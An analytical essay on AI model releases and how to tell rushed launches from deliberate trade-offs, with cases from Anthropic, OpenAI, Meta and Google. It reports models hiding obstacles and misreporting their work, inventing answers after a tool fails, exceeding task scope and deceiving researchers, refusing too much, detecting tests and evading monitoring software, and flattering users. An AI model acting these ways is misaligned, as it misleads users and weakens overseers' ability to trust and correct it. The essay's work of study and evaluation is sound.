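Anthropic made the clearest written admission of time pressure in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It disclosed that it had used the model to debug the software used to test it, to analyse the results and to "fix issues under time pressure". A misaligned model could use such access to influence its own test results. Anthropic warned that if timelines stay compressed, "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

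Anthropic did not think this had been a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because it considered its current training unlikely to produce a model with dangerous aims of its own and had found no evidence of such aims. The second reason is partly circular, because the model had helped to run some of the tests that Anthropic relied on. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, makes the same criticism, calling the circularity "acknowledged but not resolved". It also calls Anthropic more transparent than any other frontier developer.

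In its admission, Anthropic didn't say that it had moved the release date or dropped a test. It called the safety evaluation its most comprehensive yet, and the work included automated audits of thousands of transcripts. But a developer can do more testing than ever and still run short of time, because more capable models need more and harder tests.

Outside testers may have had less time than Anthropic's own staff. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz wrote that they had been given only days, which he considered too little. He had earlier criticised OpenAI for very short evaluation periods and now saw the same thing at Anthropic, about two months after Opus 4.5. He thought he would "probably" still have approved of the release after proper testing. He worried more that the same procedures would fail to stop a later, more dangerous model.

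Some outside review came only after the launch. Anthropic had promised a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work, and published it on February 10, when the model was already on sale. METR reviewed one version of the report it received the next day and another it received on March 3. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. It also suspected that the model might have other undetected problematic behaviours.

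Anthropic had planned from the start to publish this report shortly after the launch, so the timing is not a sign that the work ran late. Because the report came out after the launch, METR's criticisms of it could not have affected the decision to release the model.

### How far to trust each kind of evidence

Internal documents are the best evidence of a rushed schedule, especially a plan with the original date and a later message explaining the change. Staff write these to get work done and usually don't expect outsiders to read them. No such pair is public for GPT-5.2. Altman's memo comes closest, but outsiders know it through press reports. The parts reported show competitive pressure and a launch planned for the next week, but no earlier date. A leader may also exaggerate an emergency to motivate staff.

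Named people who worked on the release come next. They risk their reputations, and others can contradict them. But how much a statement should count depends heavily on whether it serves the speaker's interests. Suppose a developer admits to being short of time in 5% of its hurried launches and, by mistake, in 0.5% of its unhurried ones, and denies it in all the others. If an outsider initially puts the chance that a launch was hurried at 50%, a denial lowers it to about 49%, while an admission raises it to about 91%. These numbers are invented, but they show why Simo's denial should hardly change anyone's mind and why Anthropic's admission should.

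Remarks by two named critics are not direct evidence about the week of GPT-4o testing in May. Jan Leike, who had helped lead one of OpenAI's safety teams, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he was writing about the company's culture. William Saunders, a former research engineer at OpenAI, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date, but he had left in February, three months before the launch.

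Accounts from anonymous staff rank lower as evidence because readers can't judge how close the staff were to the events or what they stood to gain. But these accounts often provide the most useful details, since employees who could lose their jobs have good reason to stay anonymous. Their claims are much stronger when the company confirms them. GPT-4o's single week of testing is the best-established fact in these cases because OpenAI's critics and its representative agreed on it.

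Several articles may also rely on the same anonymous sources. Windows Central's *OpenAI is racing to give ChatGPT a flashy upgrade* repeated The Verge's report of an earlier plan for GPT-5.2, and Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) repeated the Financial Times' findings about testing, so neither article independently confirms the original reporting.

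Release dates alone are the weakest evidence. 9to5Mac noted that OpenAI took three months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 but would take less than one to reach GPT-5.2. The shorter gap may mean that OpenAI rushed GPT-5.2, or that GPT-5.1 came out late. Averaging the gaps between releases reduces the effect of such irregularities, but it doesn't show what date the developer had planned for any one model.

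## GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, GPT-6.2 Astra released

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI cancelled one flagship model and seven weeks later released another that many reviewers disliked. It faced the same rivals both times, so comparing the two decisions gives some idea of what OpenAI will accept in a finished model.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. It cancelled the intended successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, on September 28, during its 11-day pause in frontier training, but still published a system card for another model in the 6.1 series, GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26. Google released several Gemini 4 models in October and November, and Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, shortly before the company went public. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, together with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol.

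### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

The Wall Street Journal first reported on September 28 that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra before a launch planned for October, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without asking for further directions. Gangwar, drawing on the Journal's report, adds that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

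These are separate faults, but each makes the other worse. Suppose a user asks an agent to fill the gaps in a spreadsheet, and the agent exceeds its instructions by searching the user's email for the missing figures. If it then reports that the figures were in the spreadsheet all along, the user won't find out that it read the email.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. GPT-6.1 Astra therefore got worse at something OpenAI had just improved, which fits Kanchwala's report that it did worse than its predecessor on two internal evaluations.

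Gangwar writes that GPT-6.1 was expected to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help. That ability makes both faults more dangerous, because an agent that works alone for longer can do more before anyone checks. It may also help explain the faults. If training rewards a model only for finishing long tasks, stopping to ask permission lowers its score. OpenAI hasn't said that this was the cause.

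All these accounts trace back to OpenAI or to people who knew its internal results, and no outside tester has described the model. But a company has little reason to invent a fault in its own flagship. The cancellation is also somewhat better evidence of restraint than a delay that a company chooses to announce, because a newspaper reported it before OpenAI did.

### What got worse in GPT-6.2 Astra

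OpenAI disclosed several regressions when it released GPT-6.2. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the company's summary, which compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra. On most alignment evaluations, particularly those that measure work as an agent, the new models performed similarly, but they "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses the term "blocker deception" for cases where something prevents a model from doing a task properly, such as a missing file, and the model hides this from the user. The Chinese technology site GeekPark (极客公园) relays the rates in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra hid the obstacle in 22.28% of cases, up from 11.09%, and GPT-6.2 Sol did so in 24.08%.

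News coverage turned this into the claim that Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, noticed that the headline omitted the comparison model, which is GPT-6 Astra. The doubling therefore doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 is less honest than its rivals or than the cancelled GPT-6.1.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. If 11.09% is a simple share of test cases, there must have been at least 433 of them, because no smaller number produces a share that rounds to that figure. With 433 cases for each model, the gap has a *z* of about 4.5, far above the usual threshold of 1.96. (The evidence would be weaker if OpenAI had run a few scenarios many times each.)

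The table below lists the main changes that outsiders can quantify. The first four rows come from OpenAI's own tests, as 极客公园 reports them, and the next two from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Hid a known obstacle | 11.09% | 22.28% |
| Made up an answer when its search tool failed | 7.58% | 23.00% |
| Handled legitimate cybersecurity tasks | 90.7% | 78.1% |
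| Score on a mental-health benchmark | 58.7% | 53.3% |
| Hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience | 50% | 59% |
| Coding Agent Index | 53 | 53 |
| Price per million tokens, input and output | $10 and $50 | $8 and $40 |

The finding on search may matter more to users than the one on hidden obstacles, because a model that invents an answer after its search fails gives the user something false to act on, while leaving out a problem makes a report incomplete. The 23% rate applies only to searches through the API when the tool is broken. If search fails in one request out of 100, an ordinary user would see an invented answer about once in 430 requests, compared with once in 1,300 before.

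Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, and measures how often the model gave a wrong answer to those instead of declining to answer. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% therefore doesn't mean that 59% of all its answers are false, and a model's rate can get worse without the model making more false statements. Suppose Larch 3 answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly and hallucinates on half of the other 600, which makes 300 false answers. If Larch 4 answers 500 correctly and hallucinates on 59% of the rest, it gives 295. The rate is still a fair measure of whether a model declines to answer questions beyond its knowledge, and GPT-6.2 Astra did far worse on it than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (11%) and Gemini 4 Hydrogen (8%).

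Legitimate cybersecurity work fell at least partly because OpenAI made the new models refuse more high-risk requests, after its tests showed that they were easier to jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute, which also tested a version before release, needed only half as many queries as before to break through the safeguards against cyberattacks, and judged this a substantial step backwards. In September, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than its predecessor while also refusing fewer harmless ones. The November changes improved the handling of unsafe requests but made the models refuse more harmless ones.

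GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. 极客公园 reports that in 85% of test runs, the model's written reasoning suggested that the task might be an evaluation. This makes all its safety results harder to interpret, because a model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test.

It had also become better at evading the software that monitors it. In one test that involved downloading files without written reasoning, it escaped detection 48.8% of the time, up from 1.7%. The result probably reflects the model's ability to evade monitoring more than its inclination to do so, because OpenAI said such tests for GPT-6 Astra mostly instruct the model to evade the monitor.

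### What got better

The clearest improvement was in cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens (the word fragments developers use to measure and charge for text). The price per token fell by 20%, and the price of input stored from an earlier request fell by 60%. 新智元's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), from another Chinese technology outlet, reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra set new records in tests of professional and scientific work at less than a third of GPT-6 Astra's cost.

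A 20% price cut alone can't produce that saving. If the cost of a task falls to a third while each token still costs 80% as much as before, the model would have to use about 58% fewer tokens, though the cheaper stored input would account for some of the difference. Harvey, Legora and ClickUp, customers that build AI into legal and office software, said they needed 30% to 60% fewer tokens.

On general benchmarks, Astra was close to the best model available. It scored 62 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, and cost about $4 per task on average, compared with $26.54 for Fable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, points out that Fable leads only at its most expensive reasoning setting, and that one setting down the two are tied. Astra also solved seven of a set of 68 open mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős,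 up from the previous record of three.

OpenAI chose some of its comparisons carefully. On Agents' Last Exam, it reported 78.3% for Astra and 72.8% for Fable 5.2, but a footnote disclosed that it had left out nine tasks on which a fallback model had taken over from Fable. Leaving them out is defensible in a comparison of the models themselves. OpenAI's chart also included Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 77.4% at almost the same cost as Astra, but the text of the announcement didn't mention that model.

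The new models disappointed most in coding. Astra's score on the Coding Agent Index didn't change, which left it behind Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, both at 58. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 49, three points below the model it replaced, and fell 14 points on questions about how existing code works. The research group Epoch AI, which ran the Erdős test, also saw no clear progress on realistic research tasks and found Astra too cautious.

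### The reception

Eight minutes after the launch, Matt Shumer, an entrepreneur who had tested Astra before its release, called it basically unusable. Theo Browne, a software developer with a large following, called it OpenAI's worst model release ever. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who is usually patient with new models, found it erratic, odd and harder to steer. He considered it OpenAI's first frontier release since GPT-4.5 without an obvious improvement.

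Browne's review is the most useful of these because he described what went wrong. He asked Astra to build a new level for a game. After two hours it stopped and waited for him to answer a question about an internal temporary file that no person could have recognised. When he asked why part of his development setup was slow, Astra wrote four long paragraphs about how package managers store files, while Claude Opus 5.5 told him in one sentence that his drive was slow.

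Browne's hardest test was to have the model improve a Rust-language rewrite of the TypeScript compiler, a widely used programming tool. Astra worked for seven days and improved nothing. It focused so heavily on making the program smaller that it made it 56% slower. Browne told it to stop, and it ran for another four days without contributing any code.

The test shows that OpenAI was behind a competitor on this kind of work, but it doesn't show that GPT-6.2 had regressed, because earlier OpenAI models had failed at the same project after using more than $300,000 worth of tokens. Opus finished it in about two weeks for around $20,000. Much of the other criticism also fails to show a regression. Reviewers in November compared Astra with Fable 5.2, which had come out eight days earlier, and a model can disappoint people just because a rival has raised their expectations.

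Other complaints do suggest a loss. Dan Shipper, founder of the technology publication Every, thought brevity had made the model's writing harder to follow. He also found that the model often stopped partway through a coding job.

Even Astra's harshest critics praised some of its work. Browne said it catches problems in code review that other models miss, and he considered its work on games and 3D scenes world-class. It also designed a change to his servers that saves him $25,000 a month. Mollick used it to build an interactive space elevator. Noam Brown, who is not a neutral judge because he is a researcher at OpenAI, called the model "amazing".

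Mowshowitz surveyed the reactions ten days after the launch and found that most people disliked Astra, though a minority liked it. He thinks the model is very intelligent but poor at working out what the user wants. It does well when the task leaves little room for misunderstanding. This may be why it can get the top score on a benchmark and still frustrate programmers, since benchmark questions nearly always state exactly what counts as success.

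Altman conceded some of this on launch day. He praised the models' intelligence but wrote that OpenAI had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with", and promised to prioritize this in future releases.

### Why Astra can hide more problems and still cheat least

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published results that seem to contradict OpenAI's. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on their tasks. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of any model tested. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

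The two findings are compatible because cheating and hiding an obstacle are different acts. Suppose Larch 4 has to make a program pass ten tests, and one of them needs a file that doesn't exist. Rewriting that test so that it always passes would be cheating. Larch 4 might instead work honestly on the other nine and say it has finished, without mentioning the tenth. Gray Swan would have no reason to record a cheat, but OpenAI would record a hidden obstacle.

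The comparisons also differ, since OpenAI measured Astra against its predecessor and Gray Swan measured it against other companies' models. If GPT-6 Astra had cheated in 0.4% of Gray Swan's runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate would be twice as high as its predecessor's but still the lowest in the ranking.

The 22% rate also covers only tasks where something has already gone wrong. If obstacles come up in 5% of a user's real tasks, Astra will hide an obstacle in about 1.1% of all tasks, up from about 0.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Measured across all tasks, the two results are much closer in size than they first appear.

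With only 25 scenarios, a single one can greatly affect the overall rate. If Fable 5.2 cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others, its overall rate would be 4%, almost exactly the rate that Gray Swan found. Astra's narrow lead over Fable might disappear with a different choice of scenarios, but no single scenario could explain its lead over Grok 4.7.

Another independent result supports Gray Swan's. Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment part of the GDPx benchmark, about four times the previous best of 9.3%, set by Fable 5.2. The research firm SemiAnalysis attributed much of the gain to healthcare and insurance tasks in which Astra asks permission before acting and doesn't leak personal data.

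GPT-6.1 had failed to ask for permission, but asking for permission is also close to what annoyed Browne. An agent that often stops to ask is less likely to exceed its authority or to cheat, but it may also leave its user waiting two hours over a file name. Epoch AI's complaint about excessive caution fits this too. OpenAI may have trained GPT-6.2 to check back more often after what happened with GPT-6.1 and gone too far. This is a guess, but it would explain why GPT-6.2 looks unusually well behaved in some tests and why some users find it unusually tiresome.

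It wouldn't explain Mowshowitz's observation that Astra is prone to "mission creep" and good at producing whatever an automated grader will reward. Astra's suspicion that it is being tested could account for some of this gap between benchmarks and experience. If it also suspected Gray Swan's scenarios were tests, its real rate of cheating may be higher than the measured 0.8%. Its real rate of hiding obstacles may be higher too, so the suspicion can't explain why the cheating result is good and the other bad.

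### Whether both models faced the same bar

GPT-6.1's results are known only in words, which limits how closely anybody can compare the two models:

| Behaviour | GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld | GPT-6.2 Astra, released |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own work | High levels of deception | Hid obstacles twice as often as GPT-6 Astra |
| Staying within the task | Went beyond the task without checking back | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations |
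| Working without help | Expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra | No clear gain on Epoch AI's research tasks |

The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI had a working release gate in September. The company had a more capable model, a planned October launch and rivals close behind, but it cancelled the launch because of how the model behaved.

GPT-6.2 makes it harder to tell what standard OpenAI applies. OpenAI released it even though it had regressed in honesty and in resistance to jailbreaks, so OpenAI can't require a new model to match the old one on every safety measure. It may care most about whether models exceed their authority, and have released GPT-6.2 because it was about as good as GPT-6 Astra in that respect. Or it may tolerate a moderate amount of dishonesty, but not as much as GPT-6.1 showed.

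OpenAI could largely settle the matter by publishing GPT-6.1's results on the tests in the GPT-6.2 system card, especially how often it hid obstacles. Suppose OpenAI's limit is 25% of cases. If GPT-6.1 hid obstacles in 40% of cases, the release gate worked as intended both times, because GPT-6.2 came in under the limit at 22%. But if GPT-6.1 hid them in only 20% of cases, either OpenAI withheld it for another reason or OpenAI relaxed its standard in the seven weeks between the two decisions.

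### Usefulness, haste or cost

OpenAI seems to have had a firmer bar for safety than for usefulness. It withheld a capable model in September on safety grounds, but in November it released models that Altman acknowledged were not yet pleasant to work with. Greg Brockman said in an interview that about a quarter of OpenAI's product engineers had moved to help its safety teams. If so, the company had fewer people to work on the faults that Browne and Shumer complained about.

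But OpenAI limited who would encounter these faults. It offered GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT Work, in its coding agent Codex and through the API, but not in the ordinary ChatGPT app that hundreds of millions of people use. 极客公园 attributes the model's lower score on the mental-health benchmark to its answering too quickly instead of asking about the person's situation. This matters less in a tool for office work and programming. Programmers are also better able than most people to check whether the model has really finished a job.

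极客公园 sees GPT-6.2 as a hurried compromise. In its account, Anthropic and Google were taking OpenAI's customers while much of OpenAI's staff was busy with safety problems, so the company released the model to avoid losing developers permanently. OpenAI did face competitive pressure. On November 9, Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and eight days later OpenAI charged the same for Astra.

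However, a matching price doesn't show that OpenAI moved the date, since a company can change a price at short notice. The article contains no direct evidence of a hurried schedule, such as an earlier launch plan, an internal message about the timing or a test that OpenAI shortened. The evidence was considerably better for GPT-5.2, because The Verge's sources said that launch had been brought forward.

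Browne's tests even count slightly against the idea that Fable 5.2 made OpenAI rush out GPT-6.2. His two runs on the compiler took 11 days in total, and he published his review right after the launch. If he did the runs one after the other, he had a version of GPT-6.2 by about November 6, three days before Anthropic released Fable 5.2. That would mean OpenAI was already showing the model to outsiders, although it could still have brought the launch forward by a week or two in response to Fable 5.2.

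The 50 days between the cancellation and the release don't settle the question either. If OpenAI began post-training GPT-6.2 only after it resumed frontier training on October 1, it had less than seven weeks to finish, test and launch the model. But OpenAI develops several models at once, and GPT-6.2 may have been well advanced when the company cancelled GPT-6.1.

OpenAI may also have deliberately accepted some of the losses to lower costs, which would fit several of the complaints. A model that learns to use fewer tokens will write shorter reports, which are more likely to leave out obstacles. Shipper's criticism of the writing is also consistent with this explanation. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of the two models, hid obstacles slightly more often than Astra did.

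But brevity can't explain why the rate of made-up answers tripled, because a model whose search tool has failed could usually say so in fewer tokens than it would take to invent an answer. One possible cause is a reward signal that favours responses that look complete, which would also encourage a model to leave obstacles unreported. Mowshowitz's remark about automated graders fits this explanation, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

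OpenAI knew about the hidden obstacles, the made-up answers and the jailbreaks when it released GPT-6.2, because it reported them in the system card that day. It is less certain that the company knew how much people would dislike working with the model. Altman's admission came within hours of the launch, but Shumer had already published his verdict, so Altman may have been responding to the critics. But early testers usually report problems to the developer, so OpenAI had probably heard at least some of the complaints before the release.

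## How to tell haste from a deliberate trade-off

OpenAI knew that GPT-6.2 Astra hid more obstacles than its predecessor. The company may have accepted this to make the model cheaper, or it may have run out of time to fix it. Outsiders can't easily tell which, and the same is true of most confirmed regressions.

Each cause has a different remedy. If the developer was hasty, it should have waited. If it made a deliberate trade-off, waiting would have changed nothing, and customers who mind the loss would do better with another model. If the loss was an unnoticed side effect, the developer needs a new test, because more time on the existing tests wouldn't reveal it.

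These explanations can overlap, because a hurried team is more likely to overlook a fault. One way to separate them is to ask whether the loss would have reached users if the developer had kept to its own plan. If the planned work would have prevented or caught it, the cause was haste. If not, it was a trade-off or a side effect, depending on whether the developer knew. (A developer can also know about a fault, have time to fix it and ship anyway for no good reason, which is just a bad decision.)

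The losses in a single release can have different causes, so it is better to explain each one separately than to label the whole model.

### What each explanation predicts

| Sign | If the cause was haste | If it was a deliberate trade-off | If it was an unnoticed side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model improved elsewhere | Common, but the gain may have nothing to do with the loss | Expected, and the gain should depend on the loss | Common, because the training that caused the loss usually had another purpose |
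| The developer disclosed the loss at launch | Possible, if it knew but had no time for a repair | Likely | Impossible |
| The losses cluster in behaviour that no release gate measures | Likely, because a hurried team first protects whatever could block the launch | Somewhat likely | Very likely |
| The developer overruled testers' warnings | Likely | Possible, usually with a reason | Unlikely, unless the warnings were vague |
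| A repair came within weeks and cost nothing elsewhere | Likely | Unlikely | Likely, once users report the fault |
| The launch came right after a rival's | More likely than usual | No more likely than usual | No more likely than usual |

When a model gets worse in ways the release gates don't test, or its developer quickly repairs a loss, that is mainly evidence against a deliberate trade-off. Either could result from haste or from unintended side effects, so a critic who cites them as proof of haste still has to rule out side effects.

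Nearly every new model improves at something, so an improvement that accompanies a loss is good evidence of a trade-off only if the developer couldn't easily have made the improvement without the loss. Outsiders can sometimes test this. Suppose Larch 4 costs less than Larch 3 and gives shorter answers, but leaves out warnings about medicines. If the warnings return when a user asks for long answers, brevity probably caused both the saving and the loss. If they don't, the lower price does little to explain why the warnings are missing. Even a close link between the saving and the loss wouldn't show that the developer knew about the missing warnings before launch.

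A launch soon after a rival's is weak evidence of haste when rivals launch often. If rivals together release a notable model every ten days on average, at random times, about half of all days fall within a week after a release. About half of unhurried launches would therefore follow a rival's within a week by chance. Even if every hurried launch did so, this timing would be only twice as common among hurried launches as among unhurried ones.

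### When a loss buys nothing

One version of a model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measure, including price and speed, and better on at least one. If a developer already has both versions and releases the dominated one, it accepts a worse result on at least one measure without gaining on any other.

Suppose Larch has these versions on launch day:

| Version | Coding | Medical advice | Price per task | Time per task |
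|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch 3 | 70% | 80% | $1.00 | 10 seconds |
| Larch 4, released checkpoint | 80% | 74% | $0.60 | 8 seconds |
| Larch 4, unreleased checkpoint | 80% | 78% | $0.60 | 8 seconds |

The unreleased checkpoint dominates the released model, because it has all the same gains over Larch 3 in coding, speed and price but loses only two points of medical accuracy instead of six. Larch therefore gave up four points for no benefit. Comparing the released model only with Larch 3 would hide this. Larch 3 doesn't dominate the released model, because it is worse at coding, slower and more expensive, so the whole six-point loss would look like a trade for better code and a lower price.

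This rules out a sensible trade-off, but it doesn't show why Larch chose the worse checkpoint. Larch may have had no time to test both, or it may have had plenty of time but no medical test.

The better version also has to exist when the developer makes its choice. A model that would have needed another month of training doesn't count. Whether to wait for such a model depends on the downsides of the delay, as it does for every release.

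Outsiders can rarely check for dominance properly. They can compare the new model with the old one, but they can't see unreleased checkpoints or private test results. They also see the price but not the developer's costs. If Larch 4 costs Larch half as much to run as the old model and Larch keeps the price the same, the trade-off benefits Larch but not its customers.

If only a few measures are published, the old model may appear to dominate the new one because the new model's gain is on a measure nobody published. Dominance almost never occurs across many measures, so a developer can nearly always point to something that improved. If two models are equally good overall and each independent test is a coin toss, the old model will win all of three tests one time in eight, but all of 12 tests only one time in 4,096. With many measures, it is therefore more useful to ask whether the gain was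 big enough to justify the loss, and customers with different needs will answer differently.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI published two accounts of the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully allowing for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It didn't mention any doubts among its testers. A reader with only this account would reasonably have called the flattery an unnoticed side effect.

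Later that week, OpenAI published a longer account, in which it added that expert testers had doubts about the update. The company had considered whether to hold the update back despite good test results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It chose to launch, and now said that this was the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. In the user trial, people preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that HH was too quick to validate users and prolong conversations. The journalists report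 that OpenAI gave the performance metrics more weight than the team's judgment.

OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that its Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review. If the employees are right, though, some staff had identified the fault before launch, but the people who decided to launch had not noticed it.

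None of these accounts mentions a rival's launch or a deadline that forced OpenAI to ship that week. OpenAI was already working on tests for sycophancy, and waiting for them might have prevented the mistake. But Anthropic had built such a test in 2022, so OpenAI's lack of one years later looks more like a result of its priorities than of too little time before this release.

The sycophantic update probably resulted from a bad decision about a poorly measured side effect, rather than from haste. The most informative sign is that OpenAI had no release gate for sycophancy. The lack of disclosure also fits, since OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and hadn't planned to announce it prominently. OpenAI overruled its testers because it trusted its numbers more than their impressions, so that decision isn't good evidence of haste. Running the same user trial for more weeks could have made the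 company more confident in the wrong answer.

HH's popularity might also mislead an outsider looking for a trade-off, because users' approval looked like a gain that made up for any loss. People liked the model partly because it flattered them, and OpenAI had counted that fault as an improvement.

The rollback was a much clearer trade-off. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to go back further because GG had improved at mathematics, science and coding. This time it knowingly accepted some flattery to keep those gains. Altman had publicly acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, but in its first account OpenAI told users only that they now had an earlier version with more balanced behaviour.

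### Llama 4 and the version on the leaderboard

Meta released its open-weight Llama 4 models in April 2025. The main complaint was that the model people could download seemed worse than the one Meta had advertised, not that Llama 4 was worse than Llama 3.

Meta said in a launch statement, which Willison reproduces, that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on the voting site LMArena. The Verge reported that Meta had optimised that version "for conversationality". According to Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, Mollick compared its answers with those of the downloadable model and found that they weren't close.

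LMArena then tested the downloadable version. It ranked about 32nd, below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The chat version had ranked second, but The Decoder reported that it fell to fifth when LMArena adjusted for the length and formatting of answers, so part of its success came from presentation.

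Haste doesn't explain this gap well, because preparing a separate version for the leaderboard takes extra work. A team short of time could have submitted the model it was about to release. Meta told The Verge that it experimented with many versions, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Meta chose deliberately to use a special version, but this wasn't the usual kind of trade-off, because people who downloaded Llama 4 didn't benefit from it.

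A disclosure is good evidence of an honest trade-off only if readers can tell from it what they are losing and roughly how much. Meta disclosed the experimental version at launch, so checking only for disclosure would have been misleading. Heise points out that Meta didn't explain that the score wasn't that of the freely available model. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025).

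Early users also got answers of mixed quality, a problem unrelated to the leaderboard. Many companies run open-weight models on their own servers, using their own or someone else's software. If that software formats prompts wrongly or miscalculates, the answers get worse even though the weights are correct. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions and attributed the mixed quality to errors in this software. He wrote that Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready and expected the public implementations to need several days of fixes.

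That explanation comes closer to describing a hurried launch than anything in OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o. Al-Dahle thought the model was ready but the software many people would use to run it was not. Meta could have given hosting companies more time to prepare before the public launch. A repair of these faults within days is a fairly good sign that nobody had made a trade-off, since correcting the software doesn't require giving up anything in the model. But the repair doesn't show that Meta had planned a longer preparation period and then cut it. Also, no developer can check every company that runs a public model.

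The two problems are also easy to confuse. A user who got a bad answer from a badly configured server could easily have taken it as proof that Meta had put a better model on the leaderboard. Outsiders could not tell how much the versions differed until they ran the downloadable weights with correct software.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025

Google released a preview of an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro on May 6, 2025. It had planned to launch the update at Google I/O, its annual developer conference, but released it early because of "overwhelming enthusiasm" for the model, according to Google's *Build rich, interactive web apps with an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro*. The biggest improvement was in building websites. The update gained 147 points over the March version on WebDev Arena, where people vote on web applications. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the new version about 70%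 of the time.

Developers soon complained that the May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at other tasks, and Google's results partly support them. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) compares the March and May versions on 12 measures. The May version was better on two, both in coding, and worse on the other ten. The table below shows ten of the 12 measures and adds scores for the June update from LLM Stats' *Model Comparison*.

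| Test | March | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation (LiveCodeBench) | 70.4% | 75.6% | not listed |
| Code editing (Aider Polyglot) | 74.0% | 76.5% | 82.2% |
| Longer programming tasks (SWE-bench Verified) | 63.8% | 63.2% | 67.2% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 86.7% | 83.0% | 88.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 84.0% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 18.8% | 17.8% | 21.6% |
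| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 52.9% | 50.8% | 54.0% |
| Reasoning about images (MMMU) | 81.7% | 79.6% | 82.0% |
| Image understanding (Vibe-Eval) | 69.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% |
| Knowledge in many languages (Global MMLU Lite) | 89.8% | 88.6% | 89.2% |

The two remaining measures, both for long documents, fell by 1.5 and 0.2 points. Most of the losses are too small to prove much alone. But if the versions were equally good and the tests were independent, there would be only about a 2% chance of at least 10 of the 12 scores falling. Artificial Analysis' *Overview of Google I/O benchmarking results* (2025) also found regressions in some of its own tests.

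The May version was better at coding, so the March version was not better at everything. This pattern fits a deliberate trade-off, and Google published the losses in its model card, although its two launch posts described only improvements. In the card, Google described the results as similar performance across a range of abilities and significantly better coding. That fairly describes most of the results, but customers who used the model for mathematics or images would have had to read the table to learn that the update was worse at those tasks.

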